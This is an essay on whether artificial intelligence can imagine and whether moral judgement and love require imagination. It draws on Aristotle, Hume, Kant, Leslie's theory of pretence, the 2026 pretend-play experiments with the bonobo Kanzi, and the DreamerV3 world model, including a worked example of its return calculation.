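# Can an artificial intelligence have imagination, and do moral reasoning and love require it?

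## What imagination is, and what it is said to make possible

Imagination is the ability to represent what is not present or not the case. People use it to plan a journey, follow a novel, or guess how a friend will take bad news. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011, revised January 2026) says slightly more precisely that someone who imagines forms a representation that is not meant to capture how things "actually, presently, and subjectively are". The three adverbs allow, in turn, for the unreal, the past and future, and other people's points of view. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether anyone could think without imagination, and eighteenth-century moralists held that it was the source of sympathy. The argument now also applies to artificial intelligence. If thinking, moral judgement and love all need imagination, and machines have none, then no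 machine thinks, judges or loves, even if it converses fluently.

Maria Popova's essay for the online magazine Edge, *The Umwelt of the Unanswerable*, is a short modern statement of most of this (an Umwelt is the world as one kind of creature perceives it). Popova writes that thinking involves not only computation but also contemplation, which leads to imagination. In her account, imagination raises the real toward the ideal, so it requires a moral framework that defines what is ideal. Morality in turn depends on consciousness, an inner life rich enough to ask what the ideal might be. She contrasts the "if this, then that" of machines with the "what if?" of imagination.

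Not all of Popova's claims support the strong thesis, because she makes imagination depend on morality, while the thesis makes morality depend on imagination. Both may be true, but someone would still have to show separately that a machine lacks one before concluding that it lacks the other. Popova's Edge essay doesn't discuss love, but the argument is easy to extend, since loving someone includes keeping her in mind when she is away and caring what her life is like for her. The essay ends with the question open. Popova thinks that if machines ever become conscious, they will have ideals of their own, which humans may fail to recognise.

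Her picture of software is also dated. The philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan, in *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts older programs, which followed if-then rules that somebody wrote, with deep neural networks, which learn a task without being given rules for it. Training adjusts the strengths of a network's connections until its answers come out right, and often no one can state the rule that results. This does not show that a network dwells on unanswerable questions, but the sceptic can no longer point to "if this, then that" rules and has to explain what else is missing.

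### Four abilities and a bent wheel

The word "imagination" is hard to define. Kendall Walton, whose book *Mimesis as Make-Believe* did much to shape the modern discussion, asked what all cases of imagining have in common and admitted that he could not say. An ordinary example shows why. A woman borrows her neighbour's bicycle and bends the front wheel on a kerb.

That evening she sees the wobbling rim in her mind's eye and hears it scrape the brake. This is mental imagery, an experience like seeing or hearing something that is not there. She also supposes that the repair shop opens at nine. Her neighbour leaves for work at eight, so the shop could not help him tomorrow. This is supposition, which means entertaining that something is so and drawing out what follows, and she can do it without any picture. Next she wonders about forcing the rim straight by hand. She runs through the next morning,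 in which he sets off, the hill steepens, he brakes, and the weakened wheel folds. This is simulation, which means running a model of the world or of a person forward to see what would happen, and it can produce a result she did not have in mind when she started. Finally she thinks about how things are for him, three weeks into a new job and anxious about being late. This is perspective-taking, which means working out or picturing how things are for someone else.

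The four occur together in her evening, but they can also occur separately. The same mental image can serve to imagine a suitcase alone in a room or a suitcase with a cat hidden behind it, so something other than the image must determine which of the two a person is imagining. People can also imagine things without picturing them. Neil Van Leeuwen points out that a reader of *The Lord of the Rings* imagines that elves can live forever, which would take too long to picture. Philosophers disagree about whether plain supposition counts as imagination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there are several proposals for a boundary between them, but none has won general acceptance. One is Richard Moran's proposal that imagining tends to bring feelings with it and supposing does not. This difference could matter a good deal for ethics, because the woman might suppose that her neighbour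 loses his job, derive the consequences correctly, and feel nothing.

There are two rival accounts of how perspective-taking works. On one, called theory theory, a person understands her neighbour by applying a tacit theory of how beliefs and wishes lead to actions, and imagination has no special part in it. On the other, called simulation theory, she puts herself in his place and lets her own mind run "off-line" on his circumstances. Alvin Goldman and many others now hold that people do both. So showing that morality needs perspective-taking is not enough to show that it needs imagery, or even simulation.

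Then she remembers the old bicycle in her cellar, whose front wheel is the same size. Everyday speech would call this imaginative, but it seems better to treat it as a use of the other four abilities than as a fifth, creative imagination. She supposes the sizes match, pictures the swap, and simulates the ride with the new wheel. This treatment fits a view that an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry attributes to Amy Kind and Peter Kung. On their view, using imagination to escape the world differs from using it to learn about the world only in how tightly the imaginer constrains what she imagines. Nicholas Wiltsher, by contrast, takes imagination to be a distinctive process of moving between mental states, partly because theories that explain it as the re-creation of perceptions and beliefs do little to explain creativity.

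### Three things "necessary" can mean

"Moral judgement needs imagination" is ambiguous in a second way. It may mean that imagination is part of moral judgement, as an intention to deceive is part of a lie. It may instead mean that people need imagination to develop moral judgement but not to exercise it afterwards, as a mason needs a wooden frame to build a stone arch that then stands without it. Often, though, the speaker has only noticed that imagination helps, and "needs" is an exaggeration. In *Experimental philosophy of imagination and creativity*, Michael Stuart similarly asks whether people regard the link between creativity and imagination as constitutive, causal, definitional or merely a correlation.

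Different evidence counts against each claim. A single sound counterexample would refute the claim that imagination is part of moral reasoning or love. If a person without any mental imagery correctly judges that she owes her neighbour a wheel, and does so for the right reasons, then imagery is not part of moral judgement. People with aphantasia, who lack voluntary visual imagery, may be such counterexamples, but psychologists have not settled whether they have no images or only weak or unconscious ones.

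If such an adult had imagery as a child and lost it later, her case is not evidence against the claim about growth. A better test would be someone who never had the ability and still learned to judge. A machine that reached sound judgement in a quite different way would refute the claim that every mind must pass through imagination, but not the claim that children must.

A single case can neither support nor refute the claim that imagination helps. Refuting it takes comparisons across many people or systems, showing that those with less imagination, or with it switched off, do just as well. A study showing that vivid imaginers are kinder on average would support the "helps" claim but not the "is part of" claim, although writers on empathy easily move from one to the other.

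### Aristotle, Hume and Kant

Three old arguments lie behind the idea that intelligence needs imagination, and each concerns a different ability.

In *De Anima (On the soul)*, written around 350 BC, Aristotle uses the word phantasia for whatever in us makes an image arise. He distinguishes it from perception, since we see visions with our eyes shut, and from belief, since the sun looks a foot across even to people who believe it is larger than the inhabited earth. He also argues that thought depends on phantasia, writing that "the soul never thinks without an image". He holds that nothing exists apart from things that have size and that the senses can perceive, so the mind must grasp everything, even an abstraction like straightness, in the forms of perceptible things. When those things are absent, images take their place, because images are like perceptions except that they contain no matter.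 He also concludes that nobody can learn anything without the senses.

Christopher Shields, in *Imagination*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Aristotle's psychology, describes the resulting claim as holding "both genetically and concurrently", meaning that thought needs images both to arise in the first place and each time it occurs. If the argument were sound, imagery would be necessary to human thinking in both of the demanding senses. A claim that strong is hard to believe. Shields asks what image could correspond to the thought that gerunds make for ungainly syntax. He also notes that Aristotle believed in a god whose whole activity is thinking and whose thinking can hardly consist of pictures. Aristotle therefore did not hold that intelligence as such needs imagination. He also did not think imagination was unique to humans, since he grants it to animals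 that cannot reason, though he doubts that ants, bees or grubs have it.

It is also doubtful that phantasia means picturing. Victor Caston, in *Why Aristotle Needs Imagination* (1996), argues that Aristotle introduced it to explain error. Earlier thinkers had explained a mental state by its cause, but if a thought is always about its cause, no thought can be mistaken. On Caston's reading, phantasia is the activity that lets the content of a mental state differ from what is really there. Much of it is unconscious, and it need not involve viewing images. This makes the claim that thinking requires phantasia far more believable, since a mind that could never misrepresent anything could hardly think about what is absent. But it also makes the claim far less useful for excluding machines, which often misrepresent things. Aristotle also defines phantasia as a movement produced by the actual exercise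 of a sense, so a system without senses would still have none.

David Hume, in *Of scepticism with regard to the senses*, a chapter of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), asks what causes us to believe that bodies go on existing when nobody perceives them. For example, a woman sees a bicycle in her hall at night and again in the morning, and believes it was there in between. Her belief cannot come from her senses, because she was not perceiving the bicycle during that time. It does not come from reasoning either, since small children hold the same belief without any argument for it. Hume answers that the two perceptions resemble each other so closely that the mind treats them as one. Uneasy at the gap between them, it then supposes that the bicycle lasted through the night unseen. Hume attributes this supposition to the imagination and calls it a fiction. The Internet Encyclopedia of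 Philosophy's *David Hume* (2015) gives such fictions an important place in his science of human nature.

If Hume is right, people would never come to believe in a world of lasting things without this habit of smoothing over gaps. That is an important result, because the belief is so basic to ordinary intelligence. But it is a causal claim about how the belief arises in creatures like us, and another kind of mind might assume from the start that objects last. Hume also does not present the habit as an achievement. G. J. Mattey explains in *Notes on Hume's Treatise* that Hume finds his own account of imagination's role gives grounds for doubting whether external objects exist at all.

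Immanuel Kant argues that we need imagination even to experience an object. Walking round the bicycle, the woman sees the saddle, then the chain, then the bent rim. If each impression vanished as the next arrived, she would experience only unconnected glimpses, never a bicycle. She has to retain the earlier impressions and join them to the later ones. Kant calls this joining "synthesis". In the first edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he assigns it to imagination, which he describes, in a passage quoted in the study *Matter in Mind*, as "a blind but indispensable function of the soul". The word "imagination" seems less strange here given Matherne's (2015) point that even an object in front of us has hidden sides, which imagination can also represent.

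According to Jonathan Cottrell's *Imagination, in modern philosophy* (2017), Kant agreed with his predecessors that imagination has and associates images, but held that it can do so only because of a productive synthesis they had overlooked. On Kant's account, daydreaming therefore depends on this synthesis. A person who never daydreamed would still perform it, without noticing, whenever she looked at a chair.

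Kant's argument would prove the most of the three. If it succeeds, then for any mind that receives its sensations piecemeal, joining them together (synthesis) is part of experiencing an object. It is less certain that imagination does the joining. *Matter in Mind* finds Kant unclear about which faculty is responsible, and in his own copy of the *Critique of Pure Reason* he changed "function of the soul" to "function of the understanding", the faculty of concepts. *The Role of Imagination in Perception* (1996) attributes the joining to imagination. It argues that the joining that turns sense impressions into sense experiences happens before concepts come into play, at a more basic level than the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson had allowed. Whether machines can perform synthesis depends on what it includes. Plenty of software combines successive camera frames into a stable model of an object,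 including its hidden sides. If synthesis is that function, machines already perform it. If it must also produce experience, the open question is whether machines are conscious, and calling the missing thing "imagination" does not answer it.

### Does AI already imagine?

Stuart sets out the optimist's case in a short essay, *Can AI imagine?*, using the example of a passer-by who gives water to a stray cat on a very hot day. An onlooker seems to see the kindness in this, though kindness is not part of the image on her retina, and some philosophers think imagination supplies it. AI image generators likewise fill in parts of a scene from what they absorbed in training. The onlooker then pictures adopting the cat, bathing it and showing it to her family. Similarly, some algorithms produce and process something like sensory input offline to explore possibilities before a decision. Finally, she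 reasons, without mental pictures, about whether the cat would have survived without help. Stuart compares this to DreamerV3, an agent that learns from futures it generates itself.

Some of these matches are better than others. Filling in a missing patch of fur is quite different from seeing an act as kind. DreamerV3 seems to be matched with the wrong sense, since it runs a model forward, which is simulation, whereas the onlooker's reasoning that "cats are smaller, so they might last less long" is supposition. A language model, a neural network trained to predict text and usually trained further to answer questions and reason, is a closer match because it can write out that kind of reasoning. With that substitution, the case for supposition and simulation looks strong. Stuart claims only that each sense is "roughly implemented", which seems right.

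Langland-Hassan reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He proposes that all genuinely creative products result from imagination, and that AI systems make such products or soon will. He concludes that they imagine, or soon will. To support the second premise he cites, among other evidence, a 2023 comparison by Erik Guzik and colleagues using the verbal part of the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which includes tasks such as listing unusual uses of an object. GPT-4's best performance across eight sessions equalled or beat the best of 24 undergraduates on fluency, flexibility and originality.

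The weak point is the premise that links creativity to imagination. Amy Kind describes an invented character, Marisol, who solves a hard mathematical problem by an unusual route, without imagery or pausing for thought, each step seeming automatic. Kind counts the solution as creative and sees no reason to think that Marisol imagined anything. Langland-Hassan replies that imagining may also be imageless and automatic, and that part of what "imagination" means is whatever process yields creative work. This reply saves the premise, but if imagination is by definition the source of creative work, we can't infer from the fact that a machine imagines that it has imagery, runs simulations or can take another person's perspective. Theories of morality and love rely on those abilities.

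Pessimists answer that real imagination requires agency, interaction with an outside world, and intentionality, the property of being about something. Stuart replies on the optimist's behalf that cameras and microphones can tie a system's symbols to the world, and that programs can choose among options without anyone forcing the choice. The pessimist then objects that the optimist is attributing a mind to a mechanism. Dustin Stokes and Elliot Paul make a related argument about creativity. Snowflakes and sand dunes are new and beautiful, but nobody calls water or wind creative, because "creative" is a term of praise and praise belongs to agents who meant to do what they did. Langland-Hassan counters with songwriters such as Neil Young, who says that he stops writing as soon as he catches himself trying to think. This evidence shows less than Langland-Hassan wants, because Young still decides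 to sit down with the guitar and decides when to stop. His testimony supports the view that an idea can arrive without being intended, but it doesn't settle whether ideas could arrive in something that never intended anything.

Stuart suspects that the disagreement has a different source. Some of the features people associate with imagination are descriptive, such as being free of the facts, being insulated from action, and copying other mental processes offline. Others are evaluative, such as spontaneity or being the source of empathy. An optimist can show that a program has the descriptive features without persuading a pessimist, who values the evaluative ones. This suspicion fits a study of a related concept that Stuart reports in his survey, in which Elzė Mikalonytė and Markus Kneer found that people will accept an algorithm's output as art but not the algorithm as an artist.

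From this Stuart concludes that imagination is an essentially contested concept, the philosopher W. B. Gallie's term for concepts like art and democracy. Such concepts are complex, valued and open to many interpretations, and clear examples hold them together, so people keep disputing them but refuse to split them into several precise terms. On this view, people will never agree about whether AI can imagine. Stuart thinks that listing definitions and checking machines against each would not help, because everyone would interpret every definition through their own favourite.

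He may well be right about the bare question, but his prediction about definitions goes too far. People who disagree about whether a country is a democracy can still agree that it held an election last year and that two parties took part. Similarly, an optimist and a pessimist about AI imagination can settle whether a program predicts the results of its possible actions, and whether it chooses worse when an engineer disables the predictor, while still disagreeing about the word. Stuart himself states three senses when he discusses the cat and reaches a verdict on each. Definitions that contain "spontaneous" or "truly about something" are harder to apply, because people will dispute what those terms mean. Many questions about imagination can therefore be answered even though the concept is contested, provided that whoever asks them states which sense they mean.

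The same condition applies to the strong thesis and seriously weakens it. The argument from "thinking needs imagination" and "machines have no imagination" to "machines do not think" is valid only if "imagination" means the same thing throughout. If it means Kant's synthesis, the first premise is hard to resist, but nobody who says that machines lack imagination has checked them for synthesis. If it means pictures in the mind's eye, the premise about machines becomes much more plausible, but the premise about thinking faces the objection from the gerunds.

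## Pretend play in children and in Kanzi the bonobo

Some thinking about what is not the case requires no mental image. At a pretend tea party, a two-year-old pretends to drink from a cup she knows is empty. Many psychologists explain this by saying that she has a secondary representation, one she keeps separate from her beliefs about reality. Pretend play is a good way to test whether intelligence depends on imagination in this sense, because psychologists know roughly when children begin to pretend and can study what they are able to do before then. Psychologists have now also tested pretend play in a bonobo, Kanzi.

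### How to drink from an empty cup

Nichols and Stich observe in *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense* that much of the modern discussion of pretending goes back to the psychologist Alan Leslie. His *Pretense and Representation* (1987) begins with the puzzle of why pretending does a child no harm. A two-year-old is still learning what the things around her are. If she treats a banana as a telephone and stores this like everything else she learns, her idea of a telephone will come to include bananas and, after a few months of play, almost anything. Leslie calls this problem "representational abuse". It would also end the game, because a child who believed that shells were cups could no longer pretend that a shell was a cup.

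Pretending is also different from making a mistake. Someone who jumps up because she wrongly thinks she sees a spider acts as if there were a spider, but she isn't pretending. A pretender understands the situation correctly the whole time. So the child at the tea party must represent the cup in two ways at once, and something has to keep the two from getting mixed up.

Leslie's answer is that the child's mind copies a primary representation, which is a literal description of what is in front of her, such as "this cup is empty". It then puts the copy inside something like quotation marks, a step Leslie calls decoupling. Anyone can report that John said "the king of France is bald" without claiming that there is a king of France. In the same way, the copy no longer counts as information about the world, so the child can safely change it to "this empty cup contains tea". The original description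 stays the same and continues to guide what she does. The copy keeps one tie to reality, which Leslie calls its anchor, because it is still about this particular cup and not cups in general.

She can also reason with the copy. She knows that when a full cup tips over, the liquid pours out and wets whatever it lands on. Leslie thinks she can apply this ordinary rule to the pretend tea, and needs no separate rules for play, as long as the conclusion stays inside the quotation marks too. She then concludes that the table is wet in the game while still believing that it is dry.

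*Pretending and believing* (Leslie, 1994) adds that the quotation marks determine which contradictions matter. "The empty cup is full" is a contradiction, and "I pretend that the empty cup is full" is not. But "I pretend that the cup is both empty and full" is a contradiction, because both halves are inside the pretence.

He tested the account on ten children aged between 26 and 36 months, at a birthday party for a toy seal. Each child pretended to fill two toy cups from a bottle. The experimenter turned one cup upside down, shook it and put it back, then asked which cup was full and which was empty. Both cups had been empty throughout, but all ten children answered correctly within the pretence, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. In another episode the seal upturned a cup over a toy pig's head, and the experimenter asked what had happened to the pig. One child said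 "he got wet", and another wiped him with a tissue. The few failures in the session came from two children who said they didn't know or gave no answer.

Leslie also claims, more controversially, that when a mother talks into a banana, her child represents not only a pretend telephone but also the fact that her mother is pretending. His evidence is that children begin to pretend and to understand other people's pretending at about the same age, which a single mechanism would explain. On this view, pretence is an early form of mind-reading. Josef Perner accepts decoupling but thinks that a young child needs only several models of the world, and understands a pretender as someone who acts as if something were true. Leslie objects that such a child would have no idea how a nonexistent telephone could make her mother do anything. If Perner is right, a creature could have secondary representations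 without understanding minds at all, so evidence for one ability would not automatically be evidence for the other.

The usual ages fit either view. According to Leslie, children start to pretend spontaneously between 18 and 24 months. They begin to understand false beliefs at about four. In the standard test, a doll called Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes away, and then Ann moves the marble. Younger children tend to say that Sally will look where the marble really is, while most four-year-olds say she will look in the basket.

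It is harder to say when children begin counterfactual thinking, or working out what would have happened if things had been different, because their success depends heavily on the question they are asked. The two-year-olds at the seal's party were already reasoning from a premise they knew to be false. But the review *Imaginative Thought* describes a harder test with two questions about a character's reasons for acting, one about what would have been true and one about what somebody falsely believes. Only about a third of six-year-olds answered both correctly, while most eight-year-olds did.

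### A tea party for Kanzi

Kanzi was a bonobo who grew up among humans, learned to communicate using a board of more than 300 symbols, and understood a good deal of spoken English. When the cognitive scientist Amalia Bastos first met him in 2023, he pointed at her, at a colleague, and at the symbols for "chase" and "tickle". The humans pretended to chase and tickle each other, which seemed to satisfy him, and Bastos wondered whether he knew that they were pretending. *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo* (Bastos and Krupenye, 2026) reports how he responded to a version of the children's cup test, with juice in place of tea.

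In 18 practice trials, Kanzi saw one bottle with real juice in it and one without, and he pointed to the juice every time. In the test, a researcher put two empty, transparent cups on the table. She pretended to pour juice into both from an empty jug, pretended to pour one cup's juice back, and asked, "Where's the juice?" An animal that tracked only what was really there would have no reason to prefer either cup and would be right half the time. Kanzi was right 34 times out of 50 (68%), according to Why Evolution Is True's *Chimps engage with pretend objects, suggesting they have imagination* (2026). Random guessing would produce a score at least that high less than 1% of the time.

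ScienceBlog's *The Bonobo Who Can Pretend* describes several features of the design that make simple explanations less likely. The researchers mixed in three ordinary, rewarded trials for every pretend one and never rewarded the pretend trials, so Kanzi could not learn the right answer as he went along. He also got the first pretend trial right. If he had simply chosen the cup the researcher touched last, he would have been wrong, because she had just emptied it. The person pouring did not know what the study was meant to find, as Bastos explained on the radio programme Science Friday, so she is unlikely to have given the answer away.

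Kanzi was 43, however, and might have seen poorly enough to believe that there was real juice in the cup. To check, the researchers put a cup of real juice beside an empty one. They mimed pouring into the empty cup, held the jug over the full cup without pouring, and asked him which he wanted. If he thought both cups were full, he should have chosen each about equally often. He chose the real juice in 14 of 18 trials (77.8%), which is good evidence that he could tell the difference, but he chose the empty cup in the other four. He scored about 99% on the rewarded trials that ran alongside the pretend ones, so these four errors need explaining, and inattention is only one possible reason.

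Bastos thought the juice result might be a fluke, so the researchers repeated the test with grapes. A researcher mimed moving a grape from an empty container into each of two jars, then mimed emptying one. Kanzi pointed to the jar that should still have held a pretend grape in 31 of 45 trials (68.9%), and his first answer was again correct. The chance of doing at least this well by guessing is also below one in a hundred, so luck is a poor explanation for both results.

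### What else Kanzi might have been doing

In Science Media Centre Spain's *Bonobo Kanzi shows that the ability to imagine is not unique* (2026), the psychologist Juan Carlos Gómez praises the experiment but describes another way Kanzi could have passed it. Kanzi had learned that the right answer was a cup with something in it. Faced with two cups that both looked empty, he may have ruled out the one he had seen turned over and pointed to the other in case it held something he couldn't see. In Scientific American's *Do apes have an imagination?*, Daniel Povinelli similarly suggests that Kanzi may just have noticed which cup the researcher had left alone. On Gómez's reading, Kanzi would have had a hunch about what was really in the cup, without pretending anything. In Leslie's terms, that hunch would be a primary representation, though an uncertain one.

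The other two tests don't rule this out. When real juice is in plain view, there is nothing to work out by elimination, and the grape test has the same structure as the juice test. The weakness is that there are only two containers. *Mental representation of the locations and identities of multiple hidden agents*, another study of Kanzi, found that he could keep track of at least two people hidden behind barriers. It used three barriers instead of two so that he couldn't get the answer by elimination. A third cup would help here in the same way. If the researcher handled all three cups, pretended to fill only two, and then pretended to empty one of those two, Kanzi would still have two candidates if he relied on elimination but only one if he followed the pretence.

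The ten children in Leslie's study could have passed the cup test by elimination too, but it's hard to believe they did, because they also wiped the pig dry and said a toy lamb had mud on him after he rolled in an imaginary puddle. Kanzi had no chance to show anything comparable. This difference matters more than his score, since each child took the cup test once, while Kanzi sat through dozens of dull, unrewarded trials.

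Paul Harris, a Harvard psychologist who studies children's imagination, objects that Kanzi followed a pretence but did not produce one. In Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend* (2026), he says it would be "a big leap" to compare this with two-year-olds, who routinely drink from empty cups of their own accord. *Can apes play pretend?* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) quotes Michael Tomasello as saying that he would need to see Kanzi pretend to pour something himself. Leslie's theory strengthens the objection. If one mechanism allows children both to pretend and to understand pretending, then an animal that understands pretending should also be able to pretend, and nobody has shown an animal doing so under controlled conditions. Bastos wanted to test this next, but Kanzi died in March 2025.

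There are anecdotes of apes pretending. *Do Great Apes Use Iconic Gestures?* describes the gorilla Koko, at about age four, making slurping noises over a doll's plastic cup and then offering it to the doll, and Viki, a young chimpanzee who pulled an imaginary toy by an imaginary rope and acted as if it had caught on the furniture. Viki's game looks very much like a child's, but an observer who sees such behaviour once can't rule out that the ape was repeating an old habit, which is why the researchers wanted an experiment.

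Kanzi was also one very unusual animal. Co-author Christopher Krupenye told NPR (The Public's Radio, 2026) that a single clear demonstration is enough to refute the claim that only humans can imagine. He is right, but the demonstration has to be clear. The further claim that the ability probably goes back to a common ancestor of humans and bonobos, 6 to 9 million years ago, needs more support. ScienceBlog sets out three possibilities. Growing up among humans may only have made it easier for Kanzi to show what any bonobo can do. Using symbols may have strengthened an ability he already had, or it may have created one that other bonobos lack. Bastos and Krupenye favour the first two. If symbols created the ability, though, bonobos and humans may have inherited only a capacity to acquire it.

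Together, the experiments make it fairly likely that Kanzi could keep track of something he knew was not there. They provide much less evidence about whether he understood that the researcher was pretending, which is the part of Leslie's theory that connects pretence with understanding minds.

### Does pretending make children cleverer?

Children spend a lot of time on pretend tea parties, which suggests that they get something from them. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues have proposed that pretending exercises the ability to reason about causes and counterfactuals. A child who pretends that a cup is full has to work out what would follow if it were. An adult does the same when she asks whether she would have caught the train if she had left earlier.

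*A plausible role of imagination in pretend play* describes an experiment in which Buchsbaum and colleagues taught three- and four-year-olds a new causal sequence, then invited them into a pretend game to see whether they would keep to it. For example, a child who had learned that a certain switch lights a lamp would keep to the sequence by making a pretend switch light a pretend lamp. The researchers also asked counterfactual questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The children answered these better in the pretend conditions, and those who kept to the causal rule in the game tended to answer well, even after the researchers allowed for age. A later study of children from low-income families in Peru and the United States had similar results. Dias and Harris had earlier found that children will reason from a premise they know to be false if an adult uses a make-believe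 tone of voice or sets the story on another planet.

These results support part of Gopnik's proposal. They suggest that pretence and counterfactual reasoning use some of the same mental processes, and that a make-believe setting helps a child reason from a false premise while the game lasts. But they don't show that children who pretend more will reason better later. Children with better language or memory might do well at both tasks even if practising one doesn't improve the other. To find out whether pretending builds the ability, researchers would have to give some children extra pretend play, give similar children some other enjoyable activity, and later compare how well the two groups reason.

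In *The Impact of Pretend Play on Children's Development*, Lillard, Lerner and colleagues (2012) reviewed evidence of this kind to compare three positions: that pretend play is crucial to healthy development, that it is one of several routes to the same result, and that it is a by-product of whatever drives development. For language, storytelling and the control of emotion, they judged that the research was consistent with all three positions and too thin to decide between them. For social skills and executive function (abilities such as planning and self-control), they found that the research tended to count against the view that pretending is crucial.

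Angeline Lillard said in a statement quoted in Live Science's *Value of Kids' Pretend Play May Be Overhyped* that her team's review of more than 150 studies had found "no good evidence" that pretend play contributes to creativity, intelligence or problem-solving. She allowed that it might contribute to language, storytelling, social development and self-regulation. In *What do we know about pretend play and narrative development?*, Nicolopoulou and Ilgaz reply that the review was too dismissive of experiments, mostly from the 1970s and 1980s, in which adults used play to improve children's storytelling.

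Their dispute is about storytelling and doesn't change the conclusion about intelligence and problem-solving. There is little evidence that children need pretend play to become intelligent. Secondary representation may still help them, because they can also use it in other ways, such as following a story or thinking about a trip to the beach. A child who rarely plays at tea parties may still use it all day. The studies that Lillard and colleagues reviewed compare children who pretend more with children who pretend less, so they don't show how a child who could not form secondary representations at all would develop.

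### What children can do before they pretend

The order in which abilities appear is better evidence on that question. Before they pretend, infants recognise people and objects, and many can use a cup or push a toy car in the usual way. Leslie does not count this as pretending, since to the child a toy cup may just be another object with a conventional use. *Thinking about possibilities* reports pupil-size measurements suggesting that 14-month-olds can represent two mutually exclusive possibilities at once. Other studies find that children under four struggle to prepare for two such possibilities, and psychologists don't yet know why the results differ. But pretending is different from being unsure which of two things is true, because a child who pretends treats something as true while knowing that it is false.

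If Leslie is right, there is a reason for this order. A secondary representation is a copy of a primary one, so a child with no literal knowledge of cups and tea would have nothing to copy. The rule she uses to work out that the pretend tea has spilled also comes from her experience with real liquids. Imagination in this sense depends on a fair amount of intelligence, so it can't be a precondition of intelligence in general.

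It may still be a precondition of particular abilities that come later. In the test that *Imaginative Thought* describes, about a third of the six-year-olds got the counterfactual question right and the false-belief question wrong, and children hardly ever did the reverse. Autistic children developed both abilities somewhat later but in much the same pattern. The review presents this as support for the idea that people work out what others believe by imagining how things could have been different. We would expect this pattern if that were true, but also if the false-belief question were simply harder.

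Sally's marble provides a more direct argument. To predict that Sally will look in the basket by thinking about what she believes, a child has to keep "the marble is in the basket" in mind while knowing that it is somewhere else. If the child confuses the two, she will either lose track of the marble or give Sally knowledge that Sally doesn't have. Solving the problem this way therefore requires secondary representation. But a child or an ape could also get the answer right by using the simple rule that people look for things where they left them, which doesn't require secondary representation.

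## Dreamer, an agent that learns from imagined futures

Psychologists can only infer from behaviour whether a child or a bonobo is representing something absent. We have to infer less about a computer program, because its engineers know what each part computes. Stuart offers one such program, DreamerV3, as an example of machine imagination. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) write in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* that it improves its behaviour "by imagining future scenarios". We can see from its design what this imagining consists of, and whether a competent agent needs anything like it.

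### How Dreamer learns

DreamerV3 learns by reinforcement, which means it tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts itself to get more reward. Most reinforcement learning agents practise in the environment itself, which takes a great many attempts, and a half-trained robot can break things. Dreamer does most of its practising inside a world model, which predicts what will follow from a state and an action. It also has an actor network, which chooses actions, and a critic network, which estimates how much reward will follow.

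Take Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials and craft tools from them. At each time step t the game sends Dreamer an image xₜ, and Dreamer sends back an action aₜ. The world model does the following with them (the sign ~ means "drawn at random from a probability distribution", and a hat marks a prediction):

- hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁). The network f computes a memory, hₜ, from the previous memory, the previous code and the previous action.
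- zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ). The encoder q compresses the new image, in the light of the memory, into a short code, zₜ.
- ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ). The dynamics predictor guesses the code from the memory alone, without seeing the image.
- r̂ₜ, ĉₜ and x̂ₜ ~ p(· | hₜ, zₜ). Three more predictors use the memory and the code to estimate the reward, whether the game goes on (1) or has ended (0), and what the image looks like.

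The memory and the code together make up the state, sₜ. To imagine, Dreamer starts from a state in its records of real play. The actor picks an action, f computes the next memory, and the dynamics predictor supplies a code in place of the one the encoder would make from an image. The actor then picks an action from the new state, and the process repeats for up to 16 steps. Dreamer doesn't use the game during these steps, and it needs no images because the actor and critic learn from the states themselves.

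All this is useful only if the predictions are good. The world model learns from recorded real play by reducing the sum of three penalties. The first is for getting images, rewards or endings wrong. The second is for any gap between the guessed code and the encoder's code, and it trains the model to guess better. The third is for the same gap, at a tenth of the weight, but it trains the encoder to produce codes that are easier to predict. If this went too far, the encoder would make the future perfectly predictable by recording nothing about it, so Hafner and colleagues switch off the second and third penalties once the gap is small.

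The actor tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of present and future rewards:

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ is 0.997, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 74% of its value. An imagined trajectory is too short to contain all those rewards, so Dreamer uses the critic's estimate, v, for the rest. It combines the two in a formula that works backwards from the last imagined step, where R simply equals v:

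Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ((1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁)

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far to trust the imagined events over the critic's estimates of what comes next. (The published formula has vₜ instead of vₜ₊₁, but the critic learns to predict Rₜ from state t, so the term should be the value of the next state.)

### Three imagined steps

Suppose λ is 0.95 and the world model generates the trajectory below. The numbers are invented. The critic initially predicts about two more rewards, and the game continues throughout, so every c is 1.

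| Step | Imagined event | Reward r | Critic's estimate v | Return R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The player walks up to a tree | 0 | 2.0 | 2.914 |
| 2 | The player hits the trunk | 0 | 2.2 | 2.960 |
| 3 | A log comes loose | 1 | 2.5 | 2.994 |
| End | Imagining stops | – | 2.0 | 2.000 |

The calculation starts at the bottom:

- R₃ = 1 + 0.997 × (0.05 × 2.0 + 0.95 × 2.0) = 2.994
- R₂ = 0 + 0.997 × (0.05 × 2.5 + 0.95 × 2.994) = 2.960
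- R₁ = 0 + 0.997 × (0.05 × 2.2 + 0.95 × 2.960) = 2.914

The critic gave the first state a value of 2.0, so walking up to the tree turned out 0.914 better than expected. The critic then moves its estimate towards 2.914. The actor changes so as to reduce this loss:

L = −Σₜ [ (Rₜ − vₜ) / max(1, S) × log π(aₜ | sₜ) + ηH ]

π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the actor gave to the action it took. S is the spread of returns from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and dividing by it keeps large rewards from dominating the learning. H measures how varied the actor's choices are, and η, set at 0.0003, keeps the bonus for variety small. Since R₁ is higher than v₁, reducing L makes the walk to the tree more likely next time.

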